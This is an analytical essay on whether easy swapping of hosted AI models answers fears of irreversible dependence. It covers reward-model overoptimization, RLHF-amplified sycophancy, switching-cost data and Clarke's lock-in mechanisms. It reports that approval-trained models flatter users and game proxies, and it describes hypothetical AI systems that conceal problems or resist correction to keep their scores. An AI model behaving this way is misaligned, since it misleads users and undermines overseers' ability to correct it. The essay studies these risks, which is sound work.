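# Are AI models unusually cheap to replace? An objection to the claim that dependence on AI makes its failures irreversible

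## The worry about irreversible dependence, and where the objection strikes

People now use large language models, programs that produce text in answer to a request, to write, program, look things up and get advice. Few users run a model themselves. A business typically builds an application, such as a customer-service tool, that sends each request through an interface called an API to a model on the provider's computers and gets the answer back. Providers such as OpenAI train their models partly on people's ratings of the answers. Some writers on AI safety fear that society will come to depend so heavily on models trained this way that nobody will be able to undo their failures. One objection is that a business can redirect its API requests to a different model far more easily than a city can rebuild a power grid or a water main.

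A customer's ability to replace one model with another depends on engineering, contracts and habit. But even a successful replacement can leave the failure in place if the new model shares whatever caused it in the old one.

### How a model learns from approval

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process. Engineers start with a base model, which has learned to predict text from a very large collection of it, and train it further on good answers written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers to a prompt, each answer receives a score, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI's scores reflect several things, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

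People cannot score every answer in a training run, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to imitate human raters. Raters pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. The reward model gives each answer a score, *r*, and developers fit these scores so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. If the scores are equal, raters are equally likely to choose either answer. If A scores one point higher, about 73% of raters would choose it, and if it scores two points higher, about 88% would. Developers then train the language model to earn high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

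An approval-trained model is one that developers have trained by rewarding the answers that people, or a model imitating them, rated highly. The rating, click or thumbs-up is an approval proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people really want.

### When approval and benefit come apart

School tests show the trouble with proxies. A test score is a reasonable measure of what a pupil has learned as long as the teacher teaches the subject. If the school's reputation depends on the scores, teachers may drill pupils for the test instead, which can raise scores without improving learning. The University of Bonn (2023) used test scores to introduce *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell, McCoy and colleagues, 2023), which looks for a common pattern behind such failures in biological and social systems.

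In language models, the proxy can fail because the reward model mispredicts what raters would prefer, or because raters prefer something that doesn't help the user.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) is the classic measurement of misjudgement by reward models. Gao and colleagues used one "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained other reward models on its judgements, and then optimized answers against these imitations. The gold score rose at first, then stalled or fell while the imitation's score kept rising. Penalizing distance from the starting model did not measurably improve the gold score reached at a given distance. The experiment shows how a proxy diverges from its target under optimization, but because the gold standard was itself a model, it leaves open how much real users lose.

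More ratings help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), much smaller imitations and up to 300,000 comparisons. The improvement over the starting model grew roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K measures how far training may move the model. When log M is smaller than K, doubling the improvement requires multiplying log M by four, for example by going from a thousand comparisons to about a trillion. Letting training move the model further than the ratings can support risks the decline that Gao and colleagues saw.

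No quantity of ratings cures a bias in the raters. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, assumed unlimited ratings and a reward model that fits them as well as it can, and asked what would happen to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In their idealized training, the probability of each answer gets multiplied by e^(βr) and rescaled, with β standing for the strength of optimization. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correcting one. At β = 1 the share of agreeing answers rises to about 40%, and at β = 2 to about 65%. (The numbers are only an illustration, but the arithmetic is theirs.)

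Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement over correction. They took questions in which the user had voiced a false belief, had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored the answers with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the best-scoring answer from ever larger batches made sycophancy more common on those questions and rarer on the ones where correcting answers scored higher. So approval training does not push towards flattery on every question. The percentages also do not measure how often a deployed model flatters users, because the researchers had instructed the model to write both kinds of answer.

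The calculation does not assume that the model plans to deceive or that the raters mean harm. Raters may favour an agreeing answer because it sounds supportive or because they share the mistake. OpenAI did not intend to make GPT-4o sycophantic when it updated the model in April 2025. It had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a further reward signal, and it came to believe that this and other changes had weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

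### The argument from dependence to irreversibility

The best-known statement of the larger fear is the first part of Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano, who helped develop training from human comparisons, points out that some goals are easier to measure than others. It is easier to measure whether someone has been persuaded than whether they have been helped to work out what is true, and easier to measure a fall in reported crime than crime prevented. He argues that machine learning widens the advantage that measurable goals already have, because it can search through enormous numbers of strategies for the one that most improves the measure. In his account, companies end up profiting by manipulating customers, and police forces end up creating a false sense of security.

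Applied to approval-trained models, the worry runs as follows:

1. Developers select models for the approval they win.
2. Under strong enough selection, approval and real benefit come apart.
3. Society comes to depend on these models for work, advice and administration.
4. By the time the failure is plain, nobody can undo it.

Experiments support the second premise for particular models and particular flaws, but extending it to a whole society is a forecast. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a LessWrong reply to Christiano, doubts that his scenario is probable enough to worry about, though it concedes that none of its three objections is decisive. Some history supports this doubt, since people still care about things that can't be counted after decades of computing that favoured things that can.

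The objection is that *within days, customers can replace a model they use over an API, and its provider can retrain it or restore an older version, so depending on AI does not bind anyone to an AI that fails.* Someone who holds this can accept the first three premises and dispute only the step from the third to the fourth. That step does look weak as it stands, because "depending on AI" may mean depending on having some model or depending on one model in particular. An office that could no longer work without a language model might still be free to choose among several.

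Christiano's own route to irreversibility is different, though, and the objection meets it only in part. Christiano expects people to cope for a while by recognizing problems, improving the proxies and adding restrictions. Later the job of correction becomes too complex for unaided human reasoning. People hand it to systems that themselves learn by trial and error against some measurable goal, and in the end attempts at reform run into the combined optimization of millions of such systems. There may never be a moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, and a state that slows down by itself falls behind economically and militarily. None of this turns on the price of changing supplier. (A remark that reducing dependence might be very expensive does occur in the post, but in its second part, on AI systems that seek influence for themselves.)

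Carl Shulman and Christiano disagreed about reversibility in the comments under Christiano's post. Shulman thought the in-between scenarios were unstable. People with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and would largely reverse harms such as the manipulation that comes from maximizing clicks on Facebook, while people who had lost the power to reverse such harms would go on to lose nearly everything. Christiano thought people would most likely avoid catastrophe altogether, and that even if they failed, they would escape the most overt disasters for a long time, but he said this depended on their having access to AI that behaves well. Both arguments therefore depend on people having a sound model to turn to, and the claim that models are easy to replace assumes that they have one.

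### Five things that "replacing a model" can mean

Much of the objection's appeal comes from the word "replace", which covers acts of very different size.

| Act | What changes | What may stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | The provider returns to an earlier version of the same model | The provider's raters and training methods |
| Retraining | The provider trains the existing model further | The underlying model and the kind of signal it learns from |
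| Moving to the provider's next model | The model | The provider, the API and the sources of ratings |
| Moving to another provider's model | The model and the company behind it | The customer's application, and the use of human approval in training |
| Giving up approval-trained models | The training signal, or the use of a model at all | The task, which somebody still has to do |

From here on, a swap means replacing the current model with a different one while keeping the application around it.

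Evidence about one of these acts does not carry over to the others. OpenAI fully rolled back the GPT-4o update in around 24 hours, which is impressive for a product with so many users, but the restored version had also been trained on scored answers. Retraining can leave that reliance on scores in place too. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, which may well be a better measure but is still a measure of approval.

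Only the last act in the table removes the approval proxy itself, and there is far less evidence that anyone could do it in days. Shapira and colleagues mention training from explicit rules or from another model's oversight as ways to avoid the raters' bias, though an overseeing model may have learned from ratings too. Developers can reward correctness directly when a program can check the answer, as with computer code or a mathematical proof. No program can check advice on whether to leave a job or a marriage, and Christiano's hard-to-measure goals are of this kind.

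### What a repair requires

For a swap to repair a failure, five things have to be true together:

1. Someone notices the flaw, and does so while there is still time to act.
2. An alternative exists that lacks it. Rival models may have learned from similar ratings and may make the same errors.
3. The customer can afford the move.
4. The people who use the model accept the new one.
5. Somebody can still repair the harm already done. A new model does not take back a bad diagnosis or a decision made on flattering advice.

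The objection is strongest on the third of these, affordability. The obstacle there is usually called switching cost, which covers everything a user must spend or give up to change models, including labour, testing, lost performance and, for users attached to a particular model, distress. High switching costs can produce lock-in, a state in which users stay with an option they would not choose if they were starting now, because the switching cost exceeds the gain they expect. A firm that expects to gain $30,000 from a rival's model but would have to spend $50,000 on the move stays where it is. If the move cost only $10,000, the firm would switch.

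Replacing AI models can be harder for a whole society than for a firm. A firm that swaps one model for another still has the use of AI, but a country that gave up approval-trained models while its rivals kept them would lose output, and on Christiano's account those rivals would overtake it. Sam Clarke, who has also written about the scenario, has proposed several mechanisms by which its failures could become locked in.

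A failure can also last without any lock-in, because G is the gain that the user *expects*. A user who likes a flattering model and has not noticed the harm the flattery does expects to gain nothing by leaving, and would choose the same model again even if S were zero. Approval training selects for models that people like.

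## The case that AI models are cheap to swap out

The case that AI models are cheap to replace rests mostly on the fact that a business using a hosted model owns neither the model nor the computers it runs on.

### How a swap works

A model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights, which the provider loads onto as many machines as it needs. If the provider loads a different file, every customer's next request goes to the new model, and no customer has to install anything. This let OpenAI undo its GPT-4o update for everyone in about a day.

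Customers can also make the change themselves, because each request names the model that should answer it. In the sample program in *AI Gateway is now generally available*, an announcement from the web hosting company Vercel, a developer can switch models by editing the one line that contains the name. According to AI Central's *Nothing Lasts Forever*, a blog post about the retirement of models, each of Anthropic's names always refers to one fixed version, while OpenAI can change the model behind names such as Sol and Terra. Customers who use a fixed name can stay on a version they trust until the provider retires it, but when the provider can change the model behind a name, its repairs also reach customers who have never heard of the problem.

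Moving to another company's model used to take more work, because developers needed a second account and often had to rewrite the code that called the model. Vercel's earlier announcement, *AI Gateway*, says developers had been "locked into a specific provider or model API". A gateway is a service that accepts an application's requests in one format and passes each to the model named in the request. With a gateway, changing company takes the same one-line edit as changing version. Vercel advertises that a customer will be "testing a new provider in seconds", but the edit does not show whether the new model does the job well.

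A gateway can also switch models without anyone changing the code. Vercel's *What is an AI gateway* describes a list of fallback models, which the gateway tries in turn when the first choice fails. In Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*, which covers seven months of traffic up to April 2026, about 3.5% of requests succeeded only after the gateway rerouted them. Some of these may have gone to the same model on another company's machines, so the share that succeeded by switching models could be smaller. The gateway reacts only to errors, rate limits and slow answers, so it counts a fluent, flattering answer as a success if it arrives quickly.

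For a planned swap, a careful developer keeps the old model running. The developer first sends copies of real requests to the new model and compares the answers without showing them to users. If they look good, the new model gets perhaps 5% of the live requests, then half, then all of them. At any point the developer can set the share back to zero. A firm that spends $10,000 a month on requests would pay roughly $5,000 extra to run two similarly priced models side by side for two weeks, plus the wages of whoever checks the answers. (How large that second item gets is a matter for surveys of migration work.)

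Guillermo Rauch, Vercel's founder, who posts as @rauchg, wrote, "To try or switch models just swap a string". Rauch sells a gateway, but people who don't have made the same claim. U-Zyn Chua, a software engineer, argued in *Switching cost for AI models is $0*, written after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, that the cost for API users is "practically close to $0". Chua contrasted models with office software, arguing that a business that keeps its email and documents with Google won't leave for a rival at half the price because moving the data is too painful. Neither writer was discussing AI safety. Chua was asking how AI companies would ever make a profit if their customers could leave so easily. But that ease of leaving, though it worries investors, should reassure anyone afraid of being stuck with a faulty model.

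### Lead pipes

Lead service lines, the pipes that connect houses to the water main, illustrate the cost of replacing something buried. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimates that there are about 4 million, down from an earlier estimate of 9 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Lowers Lead Pipe Replacement Count, Releases New State Funds* (2025). The new estimate may be too low. If a state had sent no inventory for a water system, the EPA assumed that the system had no lead pipes, according to the Environmental Policy Innovation Center's *Full Lead Service Line Replacement Is Closer Than We Thought*.

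The EPA's *Lead and Copper Rule Improvements* describes a federal rule that gives water systems ten years to find and replace lead pipes. They have to begin by November 1, 2027, according to the National Association of Counties' *U.S. EPA releases guidance for compliance with lead pipe removal requirements*, so the work should end in late 2037. Replacing four million pipes in ten years means replacing about 1,100 a day. The EPA reports that Milwaukee received about $30 million to replace 3,400 pipes, or roughly $8,800 each. At that price, replacing all four million would cost about $35 billion. Even ten years may be too short. The American Water Works Association has challenged the deadline in court as infeasible, according to the Environmental Policy Innovation Center's *EPA Is Right To Defend the Lead and Copper Rule Improvements*.

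Replacing pipes takes more work the more houses there are, because a crew has to dig up each pipe separately. A provider that changes a hosted model does the job once, whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If the customers have to act instead, the work again grows with their number, but each customer has its own staff, so they can all do it in the same week.

The comparison with water pipes makes the objection look somewhat stronger than it is, because pipes are the hardest part of a water system to replace. A utility can change its water treatment at one plant, and every house downstream gets the result. A hosted model is like the treatment plant, while the applications, procedures and habits people build around it are more like the pipes.

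### Software that nobody could replace

Software can be hard to replace even though nothing has to be dug up. The standard example is the Individual Master File, a system from the 1960s in which the US tax agency, the IRS, keeps the authoritative record of every individual taxpayer's account. Copying a program costs almost nothing, but that hasn't made the Master File easier to replace. GAO's *Information Technology*, a report by the office that audits the government for Congress, found that the IRS had been trying to replace it for well over a decade. The agency had also suspended two projects essential to the replacement, which left its target date of 2030 in doubt. The IRS has spent hundreds of millions of dollars updating the system, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

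By 2024 the IRS was converting its old Assembly and COBOL code into Java, a more modern language, and testing the result. In Nextgov/FCW's *IRS is making headway on modernizing 1960s-era tax system, commissioner says* (2024), John Koskinen, a former head of the agency, compared the job to fixing a plane in flight. The IRS then postponed the change until after the 2025 tax season, a delay that would cost up to $70 million, according to Government Executive's *IRS delay on key system could cost up to $70 million* (2024).

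Most of what makes the Master File hard to replace does not apply to a language model behind an API. The Master File holds the records themselves, whereas an application that uses a model usually keeps its own records and sends the relevant ones with each request. A new tax system has to get every account right while Congress keeps changing the rules. And no other program does the Master File's job, so the IRS has to build the replacement before it can switch.

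Buyers of language models can choose among finished products. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from a public leaderboard where people vote between two models' answers. In March 2026, the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were rated within 22 points of one another. Under the chess formula behind such ratings, 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) for a gap of *d* points, the highest-rated of the four would win about 53% of votes against the lowest. The four are close substitutes by this measure, but the ratings reflect human approval, so they cannot show that any of the models is free of the flaws that approval training may cause.

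Defenders of the objection should still worry that AI models could become hard to replace in the way the Master File did. Nobody designed that system to be irreplaceable, but it became so as the agency added to it year after year and the programmers who knew its languages retired. Businesses have been building on language models for only a few years, so the evidence that models are easy to swap comes from young applications. We can't infer from it how easily a benefits office could switch after arranging its work around one company's models for thirty years.

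### Why the cost need not be zero

A defender of this objection only has to claim that the cost of a swap stays roughly fixed while the harm from a failing model grows. Chua makes the stronger claim that a swap costs next to nothing. A firm that won't spend $50,000 on a switch that gains it $30,000 will switch if the model's bad advice starts to cost it $200,000 a year in refunds and lawsuits. Ordinary switching costs can keep a customer with a slightly worse product for years, but the customer will leave when the product does serious damage, provided they can see the damage and trace it to the model.

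The defender can also grant that society will never give up language models, and still argue that it can replace a bad one. Towns have depended on electricity for more than a century, and they still close bad power stations. The pace of the industry helps too, because a company that changes models several times a year has the tests, staff and practice to replace one in a hurry.

This last argument depends on whether companies really do change models that often.

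### How often users move

The fastest switching between models on record is in Vercel's report of November 2026. A typical model reaches its peak use within four weeks of launch and has a half-life of about six weeks, meaning that its use falls by half in that time, according to TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models*. Within a month of a model's peak, three in four of the teams using it had moved to another, according to the French technology site Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel*. Six in ten of the moves were to a different company's model.

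These teams have chosen a gateway whose main selling point is easy switching, so, as Clubic warns, it is no surprise that they switch. They are about the best equipped to switch of any customers in the market, yet even they do not drop old models completely. In October 2026 about 20% of teams on paid models were still using Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from 2025, according to TechRadar. Much of the movement must therefore be teams shifting most of their work to a new model and leaving the rest where it was.

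Large customers often run several models already. Economists call using several providers at once multi-homing. On Vercel's gateway in April 2026, teams that sent between 1,000 and 10,000 requests a month regularly used three models, and teams that sent more than 10 million used 35. Vercel argues that for the largest teams, switching providers is "closer to a config change than to a vendor migration". That is plausible for a team that already uses 35 models, but less plausible for a dentist's office that bought its one chatbot from a software firm and may not even know which model it uses.

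Customers can also switch models often while staying with the same company. TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* reported that when Anthropic offered Opus 5 at about half the price of its Fable 5, nine in ten of the teams using Fable 5 cut back, and more of them went to Opus 5 than to any other model. Customers on the gateway changed models unusually often, but Anthropic still took at least 61% of their spending in every month from December 2025 to August 2026. Its share had dropped to about 32% by the November report.

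Andrey Fradkin, an economist at Boston University, had seen a similar pattern a year earlier in *Demand for LLMs* (2025). He collected three months of daily figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to hundreds of models. Use of a new model jumped at release and settled within a few weeks. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell and use of rival companies' models did not visibly change. Use of two Google Gemini models grew quickly without an obvious drop in use of other models, so they seem to have attracted new use.

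Fradkin also looked at four popular applications, two for programming and two for chatting with invented characters, and found a mix of models in each. This is limited evidence of multi-homing, because an application would show the same mix if each user stuck to a favourite model as it would if they all switched back and forth. Fradkin was puzzled that demand persisted despite "seemingly low switching costs". Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept its customers although it cost more than Gemini 2.5 Pro and, without its extended reasoning, scored lower on a well-known programming test. It may have been better in ways the test didn't measure, or programming tools may have worked more smoothly with it. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and they don't cover people who use ChatGPT through its own app.

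A larger study of the same marketplace found that some users stay. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens, the words and parts of words that models read and write. Most groups of new users shrank quickly, but about 40% of those who took up Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still using that model in the fifth month. The researchers attribute this to users finding the first model able to do a particular job, building their systems around it and then having little reason to switch.

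The study calls this lock-in, but its records don't show that much. A user who comes back even once in a later month counts as retained, even if they also use five other models. Some of DeepSeek's users left and then returned. The study takes this as a sign that they had tried the alternatives and preferred the original, but it also means they weren't locked in. The study's price figures do suggest that customers see real differences between models, since a model priced 10% lower got only about 0.5 to 0.7% more use.

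The most direct evidence about individuals is a survey from late 2025, reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026), which drew its main results from 237 people. Of the 170 who gave complete answers about which chat assistants they used, 82.4% had used two or more in the past six months and 52.9% had used three or more. The researchers conclude that switching costs are "negligible", since a user can open another browser tab. But they recruited through professional networks and technology forums on Reddit, and about four in five respondents used an assistant daily.

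Trying a second assistant is also easier than giving up the first. Of 69 paying ChatGPT users in the survey, 20% said they would go to a competitor if the price rose by a quarter, and 44% said they would keep their plan. People whose first assistant was ChatGPT rated it 4.16 out of 5 on average, while those who had come to it from another assistant rated it 2.82. The researchers read this gap as a sign of habit, though people who started elsewhere may also have different needs.

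The most striking figures for the objection come from *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), by Marco Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy. He estimated the share of OpenRouter's traffic that went to the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which customers can reach only through a provider. That share was 64% in January 2025, 62% in January 2026 and 23% in July 2026. Over the last six months, however, the four companies' traffic nearly tripled, from 4.6 to 13.2 trillion tokens a week, while the rest of the market grew about sixteenfold. Most of the shift therefore came from new use that went elsewhere, and a customer's choice of DeepSeek for a new project doesn't show how hard it would be to move an existing one.

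Some customers left outright. Taboga cites the start-up Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. He also lists obstacles to switching, including stored conversations, connections to other software and tests tuned to one model's behaviour, and concludes that they slow customers down without stopping them. That seems a fair reading of all the usage data, but it applies to customers who moved for a better or cheaper model, which they could recognize by running a test or reading a bill. None of these studies followed customers who left because a model was misleading them.

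### Models that nobody can withdraw

The argument so far depends on the provider controlling the computers that a model runs on. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. The developer can publish a better version later but cannot delete the old one from other people's computers.

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on August 5, 2026, a year after its release. According to AI Central, the company promises at least sixty days' notice before a retirement, after which customers can no longer use the model. DeepSeek could not withdraw R1 in this way, because it published the model under a licence that lets anyone copy it.

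Open weights make the objection stronger for a single business. A firm that runs an open-weight model can replace it whenever it likes, and no provider can take the model away or raise its price. But a whole society that wanted to be rid of the model would have to persuade or compel each holder separately. This is much like the problem with the lead pipes, but harder, because nobody can list the holders of a model the way a water company can list addresses.

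Open-weight models are also a large part of the market. They handled 56% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in August 2026, up from 13% in April, though they accounted for only 14% of the spending, according to TechCentral.ie. Most of that traffic presumably went to copies run by hosting companies, which could switch them off. Nobody can recall the copies that people run privately, and these figures leave them out because they send nothing through a gateway.

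## The case that easy swapping does not make failures reversible

Critics of the objection can reply in three ways. The hidden-cost reply is that a swap takes much more than editing the name of a model. The shared-flaw reply is that a swap is easy but useless, because the other models on sale have the same flaw. The growing-dependence reply is that swapping is easy and useful today but will get harder as people lose skills and institutions reorganize around AI.

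A little algebra shows how the replies differ. Suppose a flawed model does a firm *H* dollars of harm a year, a swap costs *S* dollars, and the new model removes a fraction *q* of the harm. The swap pays for itself within a year if *qH* is greater than *S*. The hidden-cost reply concerns *S*. The shared-flaw reply concerns *q*, and if *q* is zero, the swap isn't worth making at any price. The growing-dependence reply mostly concerns the cost of doing without AI altogether, which starts to matter when no model on sale would remove the harm.

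The hidden-cost and shared-flaw replies can also work together. The firm from the earlier example loses $200,000 a year to a model's bad advice, so a $50,000 swap that removes all the harm gains it $150,000 in the first year. If a swap costs only $10,000 but removes just a fifth of the harm, the firm still gains $30,000 that year. But if the swap costs $50,000 and removes a fifth of the harm, the firm pays $50,000 to save $40,000 in the first year. It would come out ahead in the second year if it kept the new model that long.

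### The costs of a swap beyond the edit

The reply that swapping models involves hidden work is most convincing where mistakes do serious harm. When a developer edits one line to change the model, the instructions, the worked examples and the checks on the answers all still fit the old one. A hobbyist can simply try the new model, but a hospital that uses a model to summarize patients' records has to find out what the new one leaves out, and a sample of easy cases won't reveal that. Its staff have also learned which of the old model's summaries to distrust, and that knowledge is of little use once the model changes. Testing takes longest where a mistake does the most harm, which is also where people would most want a quick swap.

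A defender can accept all of this and still argue that high switching costs do not make a failure irreversible. *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) distinguishes mechanisms that delay a repair from mechanisms that make a failure permanent, and a switching cost that a firm pays once seems only to delay repair. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly argues that a failure to recover by some date does not show that recovery is impossible, and that anyone who claims it is impossible must explain why no realistic route back remains.

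The critic can still point out that a new model won't undo the harm done while customers waited for it. But the argument now depends on how much damage a flawed model does per month, and the critic would have to show that it is large.

### When every alternative has the same flaw

A new provider's raters may like agreement as much as the old provider's did. A developer who knows how to train a blunter model may also have a commercial reason not to sell it, if users would leave for a model that agrees with them.

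Flaws can also spread between companies through the text that models learn from. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B falls into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. The paper adds that commercial vendors now usually modify their models to prevent this. Vendors suppressed this trait once they knew about it, but they may be slower to suppress flattery, because users tend to welcome it instead of complaining.

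Asking a second model is also less useful as a check when both models share the same flaw. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* describes this problem in groups of AI agents. When similar models fail together, their supervisor sees several confident systems reach the same conclusion, just as they would if they were all correct.

The defender has a good answer to the shared-flaw reply, which is that the reply fails if even one model customers could buy lacks the flaw. If a single developer found a way to train a model that flatters less, customers could switch to it within days. But someone has to build that model first, and customers have to want it.

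### How models can be both different and alike

The hidden-cost and shared-flaw replies seem to contradict each other. The first implies that models differ enough for a firm to have to rewrite its prompts for each one, but the second implies that they are so alike that switching to a rival would not avoid the flaw. A defender might reasonably ask critics to choose between them.

Two models can respond differently to instructions but make the same mistakes. Suppose a shop has a prompt with which model A answers 99% of the time in the format the shop's software needs. Model B manages only 90% with the same prompt, so the shop spends a month rewriting the prompt until B does as well as A. The shop also has 100 test questions in which a customer gets a fact wrong. Model A agrees with the customer on 40 of them, and so does model B. The shop has paid for a month's work, and its customers still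 get as much bad advice as before.

Swapping A for B is useless if B is wrong as often as A, even if they are wrong on different questions. The overlap between their errors matters if the shop keeps both models and compares their answers. If the errors were independent, B would also be wrong on about 16 of the 40 questions A gets wrong (40% of 40), and the comparison would expose A's other 24 errors. If they shared 35 errors, it would expose only five. A critic therefore needs less evidence to show that swapping is useless than to show that cross-checking is useless too.

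The differences and similarities between models plausibly have separate causes. Each company decides how its model should handle a long list of instructions or call another program, without needing to match its rivals. The pull towards agreement comes from raters and users, who are similar people whichever company asks them. But a company's own decisions could also affect how much its model flatters, so this argument suggests that both replies can be true but doesn't prove that they are. Evidence that prompts fail to transfer doesn't show whether the flaw is shared.

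Differences between models can even make a flaw harder to escape. Suppose a firm has found a prompt that stops its model from agreeing with customers' mistakes. If that prompt doesn't work on the next model, the firm has to find a new one when it switches.

### Clarke's five mechanisms

Someone who makes the growing-dependence reply can concede that customers will always be able to swap one model for another. Clarke asked why people would not stop the slow failure that Christiano describes once they saw it happening, and proposed five mechanisms.

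| Mechanism | How it works | What a swap would do |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term incentives and collective action | Whoever gives up the AI falls behind. A police chief who drops a cheap but biased prediction program may see reported crime rise, and suffer for it. | Helps only if the better model also does well on the measure |
| Regulatory capture | People who profit from the AI lobby against limits on it. Clarke cites $17 million that Facebook spent on lobbying the US government. | Lets a customer act without waiting for a regulator, but does not change the rules for everyone else |
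| Genuine ambiguity | Measured results look good, so people disagree about whether anything is wrong, as they do about capitalism. | Nothing, until someone decides that there is a flaw |
| Dependency and deskilling | Society cannot run without AI, and people stop learning the skills they would need to replace it. | Ends dependence on one model and leaves dependence on AI |
| Opposition | AI systems conceal the problem or resist correction, because correction would lower their scores. | Can remove one such system in time, but not millions of them |

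Clarke thinks the first three would delay a repair, but that dependency and opposition are both needed to make the failure permanent. To explain dependency, Clarke imagines research showing that electricity will make the long-run future worse. People would look for ways to modify the electricity network, and some would try to discredit the research, but they would be unlikely to give up electricity. This example helps the defender more than Clarke seems to have intended, because replacing a bad model is like closing a bad power station, which modifies the network without giving up electricity.

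More general AI systems could put up more serious opposition. Clarke gives the example of an AI police service that tries to minimize the number of complaints by the end of each day. It might offer better protection to people who don't complain, but it would have no reason to run a long advertising campaign against complaining. A more general system could do worse, for instance by cutting funding for research into better-behaved AI.

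Rohin Shah, who reviewed Clarke's post for the *Alignment Newsletter*, commented under it that he too expected lock-in mainly because of dependency and opposition. He was less sure about the policing example, because a city might prefer a biased program with less crime and lower costs to biased officers with more crime. Clarke accepted the point but added that choosing the program might entrench it, or set a precedent for using others like it when the stakes are higher.

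Shah also questioned Clarke's claim that AI would make failures harder to detect because machine-learning systems are hard to interpret. He thought these systems were far easier to interpret than people, so replacing individual employees with AI shouldn't make much difference. He accepted that a single system that replaced a whole institution would probably be harder to understand. Another commenter, Ofer, objected that you can ask a newspaper editor why an article is on the front page, but it is hard to find out why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a post.

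Shah expected AI systems to remain modular, with separate parts doing separate jobs. If he is right, people can replace AI one job at a time, much as the defender imagines. But if one system runs the whole institution, people can't replace it part by part, and they may have nothing to compare it with. Shah admitted that his argument from modularity was not particularly strong. He also thought that once AI was replacing whole institutions, it would probably be far too late to change course.

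### Three precedents

Clarke looks for the same mechanisms in history. Farming communities grew larger than groups of foragers and displaced them. After some generations the farmers could not have gone back, because foraging would not have fed so many people and they had probably lost the skills for it. Clarke suggests that farming made life worse on average for thousands of years, through epidemics, harder work and perhaps a poorer diet. A farmer could have switched grains at the next sowing but still could not have returned to foraging.

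The second precedent is the colonization of New Zealand, where the Māori were the only inhabitants in 1769. They sold land to the British for guns and metal tools. Each tribe had good reason to trade, since tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars, but the sales let in more settlers. In 1848 the British bought over 30% of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. The British later broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war, and by 1872 they had a large say in the country's future. A chief who distrusted one trader might have found another, but he could not safely have gone without guns. Shah found this analogy surprisingly good.

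Climate change fits less well. Competition between energy companies, lobbying and scientific doubt all delayed the response, but Clarke notes that the damage is permanent because of the physics of the climate, not because of dependency or opposition. Climate change is a better precedent for the hidden-cost reply, since it shows how much lasting harm a delay can do.

Clarke calls this evidence far from decisive and suggests looking for cases where the mechanisms did *not* lead to lock-in. The phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals may be one. After governments agreed to it in 1987, manufacturers changed what they put in refrigerators, and nobody had to give up refrigeration. This gives a defender a strong example of a successful swap, but many of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so the swap replaced one flaw with another.

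### Dependence on AI as a whole

Defenders of the objection contrast a model with a power grid, but people who worry about dependence liken AI to the grid. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, says that society may become as unable to switch off its AI as its power grids. Both claims can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about all models together.

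Hendrycks and colleagues expect dependence on AI to lead to more dependence. AI systems start by writing emails and doing administrative work, then run projects and departments, and eventually manage supply chains too large for any person to handle. At each stage, work moves at a pace that only more AI can match. People lose the skills they would need to take over again, and armies keep their AI because they would otherwise lose to armies that have it. This is a forecast, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not measure how far the process has gone. But a company could go through every stage even if it changed its model every week.

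Kulveit and colleagues argue that things could go wrong even if every AI system did exactly what its operators asked. In their account, economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they have needed people. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and firms need workers and customers with wages to spend. If AI does the work and generates the tax revenue, that need weakens. Replacing every model with a flawless one would not restore that need.

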